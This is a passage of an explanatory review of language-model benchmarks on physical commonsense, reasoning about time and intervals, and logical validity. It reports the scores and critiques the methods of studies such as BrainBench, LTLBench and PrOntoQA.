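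Models still had particular trouble when a task required an object to be in a certain place. In a separate set of 142 prompts, 14 models averaged 61.5% on this kind of obstacle and between 82% and 93% on other kinds, such as a tool that cannot do the job or a shop that does not offer the service.

A model that answers the car wash question incorrectly may still know the relevant fact. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tried several prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20 times each. The model never answered "drive" when given only the question, and assigning it a role made no difference. Adding details about the user's car and where it was parked raised the share of "drive" answers to 30%. Having the model describe the situation and the task before recommending an action raised it to 85%, presumably because stating the task leads the model to mention the car.

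This remedy can fail when the prompt is longer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4.6, reports 100 correct answers out of 100 with the structured prompt alone. When the researchers placed the same instructions inside two longer prompts, the model answered correctly 0 times out of 20 with one and 6 times out of 20 with the other. Only two of those six correct answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. Five other replies mentioned this but did not count as recommending driving. However, a program classified the replies by matching phrases and may have misread some.

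### BrainBench

*BrainBench* (Tang, March 2026) extended the idea to 100 questions, five in each of 20 categories. One category, "implicit physical constraint", consists of variations on the car wash question, such as whether to walk or sail to a nearby dock where someone will repair your boat. Another covers attempts to use something that is broken, such as using Google to find out why the internet is down. Only about a quarter of the categories are mainly physical. Others deal with sarcasm, counting, stereotypes and negation.

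| Model | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 69.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4, extended thinking | 74.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 39.7% | 24.0% |

The two hardest categories were implicit physical constraints and "wrong vantage point", which asks what someone could see from a given place. The eight models averaged 40% on implicit constraints. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, both from 2024, lowered the average by getting every one of these questions wrong on every run. The other six averaged about 53%, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 73%.

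Tang states that each model answered every question ten times, which would make 1,000 responses per model, but also gives the total as 300, which would mean three runs, and calculates the scores from that total (241 correct out of 300 is 80.3%). The category results also suggest three runs. Five questions asked three times produce 15 answers, each worth 6.7 percentage points, and all the published changes within categories are multiples of 6.7. With ten runs, each answer would be worth 2 points, so a change of 6.7 could not occur. If there were only three runs, a consistency of 74% means that the model answered 74 questions correctly all three times, which is much easier than answering them correctly all ten times.

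The small numbers also matter for what Tang calls the "overthinking paradox". Extended thinking raised overall accuracy by about 3 points in both models that had the option, but the effect varied greatly between categories:

| Category | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Social intent | +26.7 | +33.3 |
| Implicit physical constraint | +13.3 | −6.7 |
| Meaning of words like "exactly" | +13.3 | −20.0 |
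| Naive physics | −26.7 | 0.0 |

Tang suggests that a model's first intuition is sometimes right and that further reasoning leads it to abandon the correct answer. That may happen, but the evidence is weak. Over three runs, Claude gets one fewer answer right out of 15 on implicit constraints, and GPT-5.4 gets four fewer right on naive physics. One or two questions could account for the whole change. The gains on social intent are more convincing because both models show them.

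BrainBench has no human baseline. Tang describes the questions as trivially easy for people, but more than a quarter of the people in Opper's survey got the car wash question wrong. On three of the questions, no model ever gave the expected answer. Without human answers, readers cannot tell whether those three expose a weakness the models share or are just badly written.

BrainBench's questions also ask models to make a choice rather than judge whether a statement is true. A model that recommends walking to the car wash has not claimed that the machine can clean a car parked at home, and it might well reject that claim if asked directly. The benchmark therefore measures whether models use physical facts when giving advice, which is probably harder than judging the facts themselves.

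### Worlds with different rules

Models have read a lot of ordinary physics, so a correct answer about a falling stone may come from memory. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) therefore uses invented worlds in which the familiar answers are wrong.

In one of them, force equals mass times velocity, $F = mv$, instead of mass times acceleration as in Newton's law. A steady push then produces a steady speed, and an object stops the moment the push ends. Falling objects don't speed up, so one that falls for twice as long covers twice the distance. In ordinary physics, without air resistance, it would cover four times the distance.

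Zhang never told the models this rule. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read 12 plain descriptions of events in the world and had to work out the rules, restate them precisely, predict new events and review its own work. Each model made five attempts. An attempt passed only if it succeeded at the first three of these stages and its list of rules was well organised.

Six of the 15 attempts passed, or nine if we ignore how the lists were organised. Fourteen passed the prediction stage. GPT-5.5 got the physics right every time, and its three failures were all for repetitive or badly organised lists. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the most trouble with the physics. In four of its five attempts, it reintroduced $F = ma$ when it drew up the rules.

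A second world followed Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster and smoke rises because it belongs above. Again six attempts passed, four of them by GPT-5.5. Under the strict marking, models could not use words such as "gravity" or "density", even to say that these concepts did not apply. Claude failed one attempt because it predicted how a feather would fall in a vacuum instead of saying that a vacuum was impossible.

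No attempt passed in the third world, where every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second. The models got the direction of change right in all 60 of their numerical predictions but the amount wrong in 23. Most often they assumed that energy was the quantity that shrinks and worked back from there. To see what difference this makes, take a spring that swings 10 cm at first. After 100 seconds the swing should be

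$$10 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 3.7 \text{ cm}.$$

A spring's energy is proportional to the square of its swing, so if the energy shrinks by 1% per second, the swing shrinks by only about 0.5% per second and is still about 6.1 cm at the end. An answer that gets this rate wrong can still look like sound physics, because it would be correct if energy depended on the swing in a different way. A true/false test that asked only whether the swing gets smaller would miss the error.

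The models were also poor at finding their own mistakes. When they reviewed an attempt that contained an error, they reported no errors 67% to 83% of the time across the three worlds.

Zhang's test mixes two abilities, since a model has to discover the rule before it can apply it. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) stated the rules outright, although it tested penalty shootouts rather than physics. The models read a commentary and named the winner. In one version, a team scored a point each time it *missed* the net. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron Ultra, were right in all 100 games under each of seven sets of rules. Some models without a reasoning mode kept reverting to normal scoring or miscounted. Gemma 2 27B was right in 81% of games under the usual rules, but only 48% when misses scored points.

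Even the reasoning models did worse when the prompt included three solved examples. With those examples, DeepSeek-R1 scored 88% on the version where misses count. But reasoning models from 2025 could reliably follow a simple stated rule that contradicts experience. The 2026 models that Zhang tested still had difficulty working out an unfamiliar rule from observations and then calculating with it.

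### Which failures have gone?

The best models now answer the original car wash question correctly, but it has become a poor test because a model that has already seen the puzzle can get it right without reasoning. On a later page from Opper, several models choose to take the car, and one of them, Sonar Pro, cites the car wash test itself in its explanation.

Strong models still failed on new questions of the same kind in mid-2026. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,145 requests that assume something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres underwater. The requests include numbers and details that invite a calculation, but the correct response is to point out the problem and not produce a plan.

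| Model | Avoided the trap | Never mentioned the problem | Mentioned it but complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 31.1% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 32.4% | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 41.1% | 13.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 28.6% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4% | 51.8% | 33.2% |

Wu and colleagues had a strong reasoning model attempt each request, kept those it failed, and rewrote many of the others to hide the trap better. The resulting failure rates show that such failures were easy to find in models released as late as April 2026, but they do not measure how often an ordinary user would encounter one. Later models may well do better.

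Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the necessary knowledge but fail to use it. They took cases in which four of the models had mentioned the problem but complied anyway, and asked again without the distracting task. More than 90% of the new answers were correct. But the models had already shown that they knew about the problem in those cases. The researchers did not retest requests where the model never mentioned the problem, which is where missing knowledge is most likely.

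Their other experiment is better evidence. They reran the whole set after telling two models to check whether a task was feasible before starting, and both models avoided many more traps. But every request in the set is impossible, so a model that had only become more likely to call any request impossible would also improve. Li and colleagues found a case of this kind with their paired scenarios. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on questions with a real obstacle but made it no better at recognizing when the obstacle was absent.

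## Can models judge statements about time?

A model needs only the logic of time to judge the earlier statement about the meeting and lunch, but it needs everyday knowledge of how long things take to judge "Boiling an egg takes longer than flying to Australia". The logic is easier to test at scale because a program can write the statements and work out which are true.

### Relations between intervals

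On one evening at a friend's house, a film runs from 7:00 to 9:00, with a phone call from 7:30 to 7:45. Dinner lasts from 8:30 to 10:00, and the walk home from 10:00 to 10:20. In 1983 the computer scientist James Allen listed the ways two such intervals can relate to each other.

| Relation | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A before B | A ends, and B starts later | the call is before dinner |
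| A meets B | B starts exactly when A ends | dinner meets the walk |
| A overlaps B | A starts first, B starts before A ends, B ends last | the film overlaps dinner |
| A during B | A starts after B and ends before it | the call is during the film |
| A starts B | both start together, A ends first | the soup starts dinner |
| A finishes B | both end together, A starts later | dessert finishes dinner |

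Reversing these gives another six ("dinner is after the call"), and "equals" makes thirteen. Exactly one of the thirteen holds between any two intervals. Allen's "overlaps" is narrower than the everyday word. Most people would agree that the call and the film overlapped, but in Allen's terms the call was *during* the film, so "the call overlaps the film" is false. A test that doesn't define "overlaps" will mark a model wrong for using the word in its ordinary sense.

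Some combinations of time relations determine a new one. If the call is during the film and the film is before the walk, then the call is before the walk. But if the film overlaps dinner and dinner overlaps a thunderstorm, the film may end before the storm starts, end exactly when it starts, or overlap it.

Logicians write such statements with operators. $\langle A\rangle p$ is true of an interval if $p$ holds on some interval that starts exactly when this one ends, and $\langle L\rangle p$ if $p$ holds on some interval that starts later than that. This formula is valid:

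$$\langle A\rangle\langle A\rangle p \rightarrow \langle L\rangle p$$

In plain words, if something comes straight after the film and a storm comes straight after that, then the storm starts some time after the film ends, because whatever came in between took time. The formula $\langle L\rangle p \rightarrow \langle A\rangle p$ looks similar, but it is true on some evenings and false on others, since a storm that starts later need not start the moment the film ends.

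### How to make formulas with known labels

In *Assessing the (In)Ability of LLMs to Reason in Interval Temporal Logic* (2025), Bellodi, Casavecchia and colleagues asked models whether formulas of this kind were valid. Their logic has one operator for each of Allen's relations except "equals", and time in it moves in whole steps. They built their test from formulas that logicians had already established as valid, because no program can determine the validity of every formula in this logic, and so a solver couldn't label all the formulas in a random set.

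1. They collected valid formulas from published axiom systems and from published equivalences between the operators.
2. A program derived new formulas by rules that preserve validity. It could replace $p$ throughout with any other formula, or put "on every interval that stands in this relation to the present one" in front. Given two valid formulas $\varphi$ and $\varphi \rightarrow \psi$, it could also take $\psi$ by itself.
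3. They took valid formulas of the form "if $\varphi$ then $\psi$" and split them at random into two halves. In one half they put two negations in front of each formula, which leaves its meaning unchanged. In the other they put one, which makes the formula false in every case.
4. They moved the negations inward to a randomly chosen depth, so that a single "not" at the front would no longer mark the non-valid formulas.

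With one negation moved inward, the formula about the storm becomes

$$\langle A\rangle\langle A\rangle p \wedge [L]\neg p,$$

where $\wedge$ is "and", $\neg$ is "not" and $[L]$ is "on every later interval". It now asserts that a storm comes after the thing after the film, and also that no storm ever starts later. With two negations moved inward it becomes $[A][A]\neg p \vee \langle L\rangle p$, where $\vee$ is "or", and it is still valid.

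This doesn't quite remove the risk of the form giving away the label, although Bellodi and colleagues write that it does. By their own description, moving a single negation inward always produces an "and" at the outermost level, whereas two negations end in an "or" or cancel out. Moving the negations further in never changes this, so a program could label every formula from its outermost symbols without understanding anything about time.

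### The results

The researchers generated 1,000 valid and 1,000 non-valid formulas, with up to 139 symbols and operators nested up to 11 deep. They tested five models on these formulas, using nine prompts for each model. One prompt was a single sentence asking for the label. The other eight covered every combination of three additions: a description of the logic, six labelled examples and an instruction to reason step by step. The table compares the prompt with none of these additions to each model's best prompt.

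| | No additions: valid / non-valid judged correctly | Best prompt: valid / non-valid judged correctly | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.35 / 0.91 | 0.87 / 0.78 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 0.04 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.51 / 0.73 | 0.61 / 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.12 / 0.96 | 0.48 / 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.07 / 0.97 | 0.48 / 0.80 | 0.64 |

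With no additions to the prompt, DeepSeek V3 rejected essentially all the non-valid formulas but recognised only 4% of the valid ones. Its answers almost entirely reflected response bias, and its accuracy of 0.52 was close to guessing. All five models leaned towards "invalid" on this prompt. Bellodi and colleagues point out that a formula picked at random is most likely not valid, so "invalid" is a sensible guess for a model that can't tell.

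The prompts without the step-by-step instruction also told the models to give only the label, without explanation. Few logicians could judge a 139-symbol formula without writing out the steps. Adding only the step-by-step instruction raised DeepSeek V3's score from 0.52 to 0.73. Even the one-sentence prompt, which neither asked for reasoning nor forbade it, gave 0.65.

### Do the conclusions follow?

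Bellodi and colleagues conclude that language models are unreliable at logical reasoning on unseen problems, and that statistical tools may be unsuitable for logical tasks. They also write that a bad result on such a test would prove that a model lacks general intelligence. The scores are poor, but they don't support such broad claims.

Every non-valid formula in the test is a contradiction. The test includes no formulas that are true in some cases and false in others, such as $\langle L\rangle p \rightarrow \langle A\rangle p$, which make validity hard to judge. If every formula is either always true or always false, checking one case is enough. If there is never a storm, $\langle A\rangle\langle A\rangle p \wedge [L]\neg p$ is false, so it must be a contradiction, and $[A][A]\neg p \vee \langle L\rangle p$ is true, so it must be valid. The same shortcut would wrongly judge $\langle L\rangle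 p \rightarrow \langle A\rangle p$ valid, because it is also true when there is never a storm.

This may help to explain the results of another experiment, in which Llama 4 judged 500 short formulas from five classes of computational difficulty. Its accuracy hardly differed between the classes. Bellodi and colleagues attribute its generally high scores to the formulas being short, but the task of distinguishing valid formulas from contradictions also avoids most of the difficulty that defines the classes.

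Some labels are doubtful too. One of the sample axioms is

$$\langle B\rangle\langle B\rangle p \leftrightarrow \langle B\rangle p,$$

where $\langle B\rangle p$ means that $p$ holds on a shorter interval with the same start. This is valid if time is continuous, but not if it moves in whole steps. Take the interval from 0 to 2 and let $p$ hold only from 0 to 1. Then $\langle B\rangle p$ is true, but $\langle B\rangle\langle B\rangle p$ is false, because nothing shorter fits inside a single step. A second axiom on the list, $\langle A\rangle\langle A\rangle\langle A\rangle p \leftrightarrow \langle A\rangle\langle A\rangle p$, fails for a similar reason. Formulas derived from these axioms could carry the label "valid" wrongly, and a model that judged them correctly would lose marks. It is unclear how many of the 1,000 are affected.

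Two of these flaws made the test easier than its designers intended, and the models still did badly. This is fair evidence that these five models, all from early 2025, were poor at judging statements about time, particularly when they had to answer immediately.

### Moments instead of intervals

*LTLBench* (Tang and Belle, 2024) is an earlier test that treats time as a sequence of moments. It uses linear temporal logic, which has operators for "next", "eventually" and "always". A program generates a random map of which events can follow which, and adds a hypothesis for the language model to judge as true or false. NuSMV, a model checker, verifies the hypothesis to supply the correct label. In one worked example, event 3 happens at the start, so the hypothesis that "event 1 or event 3" eventually holds is true immediately.

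The benchmark has 2,000 problems. A later version of the study covers 12 models. GPT-5-mini did best, scoring 79.7% when asked directly and 94.0% when the prompt included worked examples. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 53.3% and 60.4%. DeepSeek's reasoning model did worse than its ordinary chat model on every kind of prompt. The researchers suspect that it had learned the wrong kind of reasoning steps in training. They also capped replies at 2,000 tokens, which could cut a reasoning model off before it gave its answer.

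Increasing the number of events from two to nine lowered the accuracy of three models by 18 percentage points on average. Longer hypotheses had a less regular effect. Without worked examples, accuracy dropped at three operators and then recovered for a while as the hypotheses grew. The researchers read the replies and found that the models often answered three-operator problems with little or no reasoning but worked through the longer ones. Some mistakes were simple. GPT-4o mini correctly noted that event 3 had to follow event 1 and that event 2 came after event 3, but then concluded that event 2 was the next event after event 1. It confused "next" with "later", which is much the same distinction as the one between $\langle A\rangle$ and $\langle L\rangle$.

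*Test of Time* (2025) also uses invented events, so models can't answer from remembered facts. Its results depended heavily on how many facts the prompt listed and in what order.

### Newer reasoning models

Strong reasoning models now make very few mistakes on short questions about Allen's relations. In *QSTRBench*, Cohn and Blackwell (2026) asked 32 models questions like "If x overlaps y and y overlaps z, what are the possible relations between x and z?" An answer counted as correct only if it named every possible relation and no others. GPT-5.2, at high reasoning effort, was asked about all 169 combinations of relations three times and made one mistake in 507 answers. It made six more mistakes on questions about which relation can come next as two intervals move or stretch.

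Allen's paper has about 13,000 citations and its table of combinations is public, so a model might have memorized the table. Cohn and Blackwell checked this with an older reasoning model, o1, by replacing the names of the relations with invented words. Its accuracy barely changed, but they did not repeat the check on GPT-5.2.

How much a model reasoned mattered more than when it was released. On the whole benchmark, which also covers relations in space, GPT-5 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 at its default setting scored 89%, but GPT-5.1, released between them, scored 22%. GPT-5.1 used an average of 24 tokens per question, compared with 4,149 for GPT-5. On questions that also compared the lengths of intervals, several models gave an impossible relation as an answer, in which one interval is during another but longer than it. This answer appeared 174 times, including 27 times from GPT-5.1 and none from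 GPT-5.2.

*A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses yes/no questions, which are closer to true/false statements. For example, if A is after C and B is during C, is A after B? The answer is yes. The 1,200 questions range from three events with two facts to 16 events with about 60 facts. Models had to write out their steps, and a solver checked each one.

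| | Right answer, all steps valid | Right answer, a faulty step | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0% | 13.9% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.8% | 12.2% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.5% | 7.8% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 41.1% | 28.0% | 69.1% |

Zhou and colleagues call the middle column spurious guessing. That is a little harsh, because a step had to name exactly the relations that the facts left open, and a true but vaguer step counted as faulty. For the last column, the program makes one question whose answer is "yes" and twelve whose answer is "no" for each pair of events. Unless the researchers balanced the sample, answering "no" every time would be right 92% of the time. The column for valid steps is therefore the safer guide.

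Models still do worse on harder questions. On the hardest ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a right answer with valid steps 75.5% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 60.5% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 failed mostly because replies were limited to 8,192 tokens, and 74 of its 200 attempts hit that limit. It answered 125 of the other 126 correctly, 121 of them with every step valid.

### Order and duration in ordinary life

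Stories rarely state the relations between events this directly. A narrator may mention an interview and only later reveal that the application "had actually been shortlisted in July". Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote 360 such passages and asked five models to fill in a grid with the Allen relation between every pair of events. The best model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, got 45% of the pairs right, while always answering "before" would have got 61% right.

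Most of that gap came from formatting. If a row of the grid had one symbol too many or too few, the scoring program discarded the whole row. When the researchers recovered what they could from the broken rows, the model matched the "always before" program. On the pairs that the strict scoring kept, the model was right 75% of the time, compared with 59% for "always before", and its accuracy rose to 82% in passages with 15 or fewer events.

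The models did best on "before" and "after", less well on "during", and hardly ever identified an overlap correctly. They had the most trouble with flashbacks when both the story and the list of events put the later event first. Some of their apparent errors are due to the answer keys, since 32 of the 360 keys contradict themselves. The test also required filling in a large grid, and a model might do better at judging a single statement about a story.

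*EvOrderBench* (2026) tests whether models can order two actions using still frames from videos, and whether they withhold an answer when the frames don't establish the order. The best openly downloadable models it tested order the actions nearly as accurately as the closed models do. But these open models tend to give an order even when the frames show only one of the actions.

There is less evidence on durations. *COM2SENSE* includes pairs of statements about time, but GPT-4's score on it covers all of its topics. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) tests whether models can tell which of two tasks would take them longer. They were nearly always right about randomly chosen pairs, in which one task often took two to four times as long as the other. On 26 pairs that the researchers chose to make rules of thumb such as "code takes longer than summaries" unreliable, GPT-5 was right 46% of the time.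 It usually chose wrongly when the task that looked harder was quicker. However, these questions are about the model's own running times, which it has no clock to measure, so its mistakes are weak evidence about whether it knows how long other things take, such as boiling an egg.

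## Can models judge logical truth?

"All fish have feathers, and every salmon is a fish, so every salmon has feathers" is a valid argument with a false premise and a false conclusion. It is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if both premises were. With "sparrow" in place of "salmon", the argument is still valid, but both premises are false and the conclusion is true. To judge the validity of such arguments, people have to put aside what they know about fish and birds, which they find surprisingly hard.

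### Believable conclusions

Psychologists call it a content effect when a problem's subject matter sways people's judgement of its logic. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen et al., 2022) compared people and models on three kinds of problem. It kept the logical form fixed and varied whether the content agreed with everyday beliefs, contradicted them or was nonsense.

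People and models both did well on simple inferences, and the content mattered little. Both were less accurate on syllogisms, which are two-premise arguments like the one about salmon. They did significantly better on these when the content supported the logic.

Both did worst on the Wason selection task. In its classic form, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards that could disprove the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 4 on the other". The answer is A and 7, but most people get it wrong. They do better with a realistic rule such as "anyone drinking beer must be over 18", where the cards to check are obviously the beer drinker's and the 16-year-old's. The models also did better with realistic rules, but not necessarily because they reason as people do. Text contains far more sensible arguments than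 absurd ones, and that alone might produce the same pattern.

By late 2025 the effect had almost disappeared in some models but not in others. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on syllogisms and compared their accuracy when the correct verdict agreed with everyday belief and when it conflicted with it. The table shows results for six of the models.

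| | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% | 46.9 |

A model that judged only by whether the conclusion was believable would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. Llama 3.2 3B did worse than guessing when logic and belief conflicted, so it evidently based many of its verdicts on belief. The average gap over all 14 models was 10.8 points, but few models were close to that. Size doesn't explain the differences, since GPT-OSS-20B is much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B. Reasoning before answering doesn't explain them either, since Qwen3-Next Thinking is a reasoning model.

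Later studies found the same bias elsewhere. According to the review in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), models choosing among several conclusions preferred plausible ones whether or not they followed, and the effect extends to other rules of inference. A 2026 competition described in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) penalises it directly. The competition uses 960 syllogisms, balanced between valid and invalid and between believable and unbelievable, and computes

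$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \ln(1 + CE)},$$

where $CE$ is the size of the content effect. If $CE$ is in percentage points, a model with 95% accuracy and an effect of 5 points scores only about 34, so the penalty is severe.

### What "not" does to an answer

Putting "not" into a statement reverses its truth, which makes negation one of the simplest operations in logic. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues tested it by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions with known answers. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" becomes "What is not the capital of Spain?", and any city except Madrid is a correct answer. The questions came from six benchmarks covering facts, reasoning and pictures.

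The researchers looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly without the negation. With the negation added, the eight models repeated the same answer in 37% to 71% of cases, with rates of 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it, although knowing the answer well should make it easier to rule out.

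The researchers found a possible reason by examining activations inside four openly downloadable models. The negation shifted the activations at the last token of the prompt in much the same direction whatever the question was about. When the researchers subtracted this shift in Gemma 3 12B, the model returned to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The shift weakens the parts of the model that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens others that favour some city or other, often "Paris". If "Madrid" starts with very strong support, the model may still give that answer.

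These failure rates can't be applied to true/false verdicts, which Yoon and colleagues' questions do not test. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is an odd question, and a reader might take the "not" for a slip. A model that answers "Madrid" could still correctly judge "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" to be false.

### Generated statements about sets

Negation did make true/false verdicts unreliable in an earlier test. For *On the logical skills of large language models*, Ibragimov, Jentzen and Kuckuck (2025) wrote a program that generates statements in first-order logic, the logic of "for every" and "there exists". A typical statement is: "There exist sets A, B and C such that A is a member of B, B is a member of C, and C is a member of A." This is false because in standard set theory a chain of memberships can never lead back to the set it started from. Without the last condition,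 the statement would be true.

The program also uses "is a subset of" and "is a proper subset of". Equal sets are subsets of each other, so a loop made only of "subset" conditions doesn't make a statement false. Ibragimov and colleagues prove that a statement of this kind is false exactly when its conditions contain a loop with at least one membership or proper subset condition. A program can easily find such loops, so every label is certain.

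The table shows how often four models were right when they had to answer with only "yes" or "no". Half the statements were true.

| | 2 conditions | 10 conditions | 2 conditions, negated form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 100% | 75.0% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 99.5% | 70.8% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100% | 72.7% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (September 2024) | 100% | 78.8% | 50.3% |

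The negated form makes the same kind of claim less directly. It replaces "there are sets such that A is in B and B is in C" with "it is not true that, for all sets, A is not in B or B is not in C". This adds a "for all", an "or" and three negations, so the drop to near-chance accuracy can't be attributed to a single "not". Several smaller models scored exactly 50.0%, as they would if they gave the same verdict every time.

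Most of the stronger models were more accurate when they wrote out their steps. On a mixed set of 756 statements, doing so raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 78.7% to 96.3% and GPT-4o's from 80.6% to 88.8%, although Llama 3.1 405B stayed at 83%. Notation also affected the accuracy of some weak models. Claude 3 Haiku judged 58% of two-condition statements correctly when they were written in symbols and 94% when they were written in words.

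Ibragimov and colleagues then made a set of 200 harder statements, with 6 to 12 variables and up to four negations. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, got 53.5% right, and nearly a tenth of its replies contained no clear verdict. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 got 98.5% right at its highest effort setting. Another OpenAI reasoning model, o3-mini, scored 56.5% at low effort, 90% at medium and 96.5% at high. More reasoning therefore raised o3-mini's score by 40 points, close to the 45-point gap between GPT-4o and o1. All of these models date from February 2025 or earlier.

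### True or false, given these premises

A more everyday test states some premises and asks whether a further statement is true. In an invented example, the premises are "Every whale is a fish. Every fish has feathers. Sam is a whale." The statement "Sam has feathers" is then true, because only the stated premises count. In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) tested leading models from December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025 on 300 problems of this type from PrOntoQA, a puzzle generator. They chose its hardest conditions, which include irrelevant sentences and premises that contradict reality. Each problem took one to three steps.

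| | Plain prompt | Tokens written | Told to work forward from the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2023) | 47% | 20 | 69% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 83% | 2 | 95% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 93.3% | 300 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 73.3% | 88 | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 94.3% | 1,812 | 97% |
| o3 (2025) | 96.7% | 891 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 98.7% | 214 | 100% |

The token counts are for the plain prompt. By the researchers' strict criterion, a score between about 41% and 59% on 300 problems is compatible with guessing, so GPT-3's 47% is no evidence of ability. GPT-4 usually printed a bare "True" or "False". GPT-4o wrote out steps without being told to, and most of its lead disappears when GPT-4 gets suitable instructions. McGinness and Baumgartner conclude that progress between 2023 and 2024 came mainly from getting models to write their reasoning by default, through training or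 hidden prompts, and that the reasoning models of 2025 were a real improvement. The table mostly supports this, but o3's perfect score covers only 123 problems because the researchers ran into limits on their computing budget.

They also tested three small models, with 10 to 14 billion parameters, that only translated each problem into a standard logical form and left a solver called Z3 to work out the answer. These combinations scored between 98.3% and 100%, using about a fifth as much computation as DeepSeek-R1. Z3 took at most 10 milliseconds per problem.

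In most of these runs, the researchers also checked the translation. They gave Z3 the premises twice, once with the query and once with its negation. The premises prove or disprove every query in this test, so exactly one of the two versions should be satisfiable. If Z3 gave the same answer both times, the translation was wrong, and the model had to try again. The check can't catch every error. If a model translates "every whale is a fish" as "every fish is a whale", exactly one version may still be satisfiable, but it may be the wrong one.

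### Satisfiable or not?

PrOntoQA problems need at most three steps along a single line of argument. In satisfiability problems, the conditions interact. Here are five about a party:

- Ana or Ben comes.
- If Ana comes, Cleo comes.
- If Ben comes, Cleo comes.
- If Cleo comes, Ana stays away.
- If Cleo comes, Ben comes.

In symbols, with $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the three guests, this is

$$(a \vee b) \wedge (\neg a \vee c) \wedge (\neg b \vee c) \wedge (\neg c \vee \neg a) \wedge (\neg c \vee b).$$

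The formula is satisfiable, because Ben and Cleo can come while Ana stays away. Changing the final $b$ to $\neg b$ turns the last condition into "If Cleo comes, Ben stays away". Cleo still has to come, because at least one of Ana and Ben must come, and Cleo comes if either does. But then both Ana and Ben must stay away, which breaks the first condition. Changing one literal (a variable or its negation) has therefore made the formula unsatisfiable.

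Zhang and colleagues gave 12 models pairs of formulas that differ by a single edit like this one. Each condition has three parts, and each formula has 3.5 to 4 conditions per variable, so a formula with 25 variables has about 90 to 100. They made 70 pairs for each size and asked the models to work step by step. If a model judged a formula satisfiable, it also had to give a value for every variable.

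Before using pairs, they tried ordinary random formulas with 75 variables. Most models called nearly every formula satisfiable, so their accuracy was close to 100% at 3.5 conditions per variable and fell towards 0% at 5 or more. Only GPT-5's share of "satisfiable" answers fell steadily as the number of conditions per variable rose, though far more gradually than it should have. The bias towards "satisfiable" is the opposite of the one in the interval logic test, where models leaned towards "invalid".

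Such a habit does not raise pairwise accuracy. With 5 or 10 variables, the better models' pairwise accuracy was close to 1. With 25 or more variables, every model except GPT-5 had an ordinary accuracy of around 50%, and models without a reasoning mode typically got fewer than 20% of pairs right. GPT-5 got 55 of 70 pairs right (0.79) with 25 variables, but its pairwise accuracy fell to 0.35 with 50.

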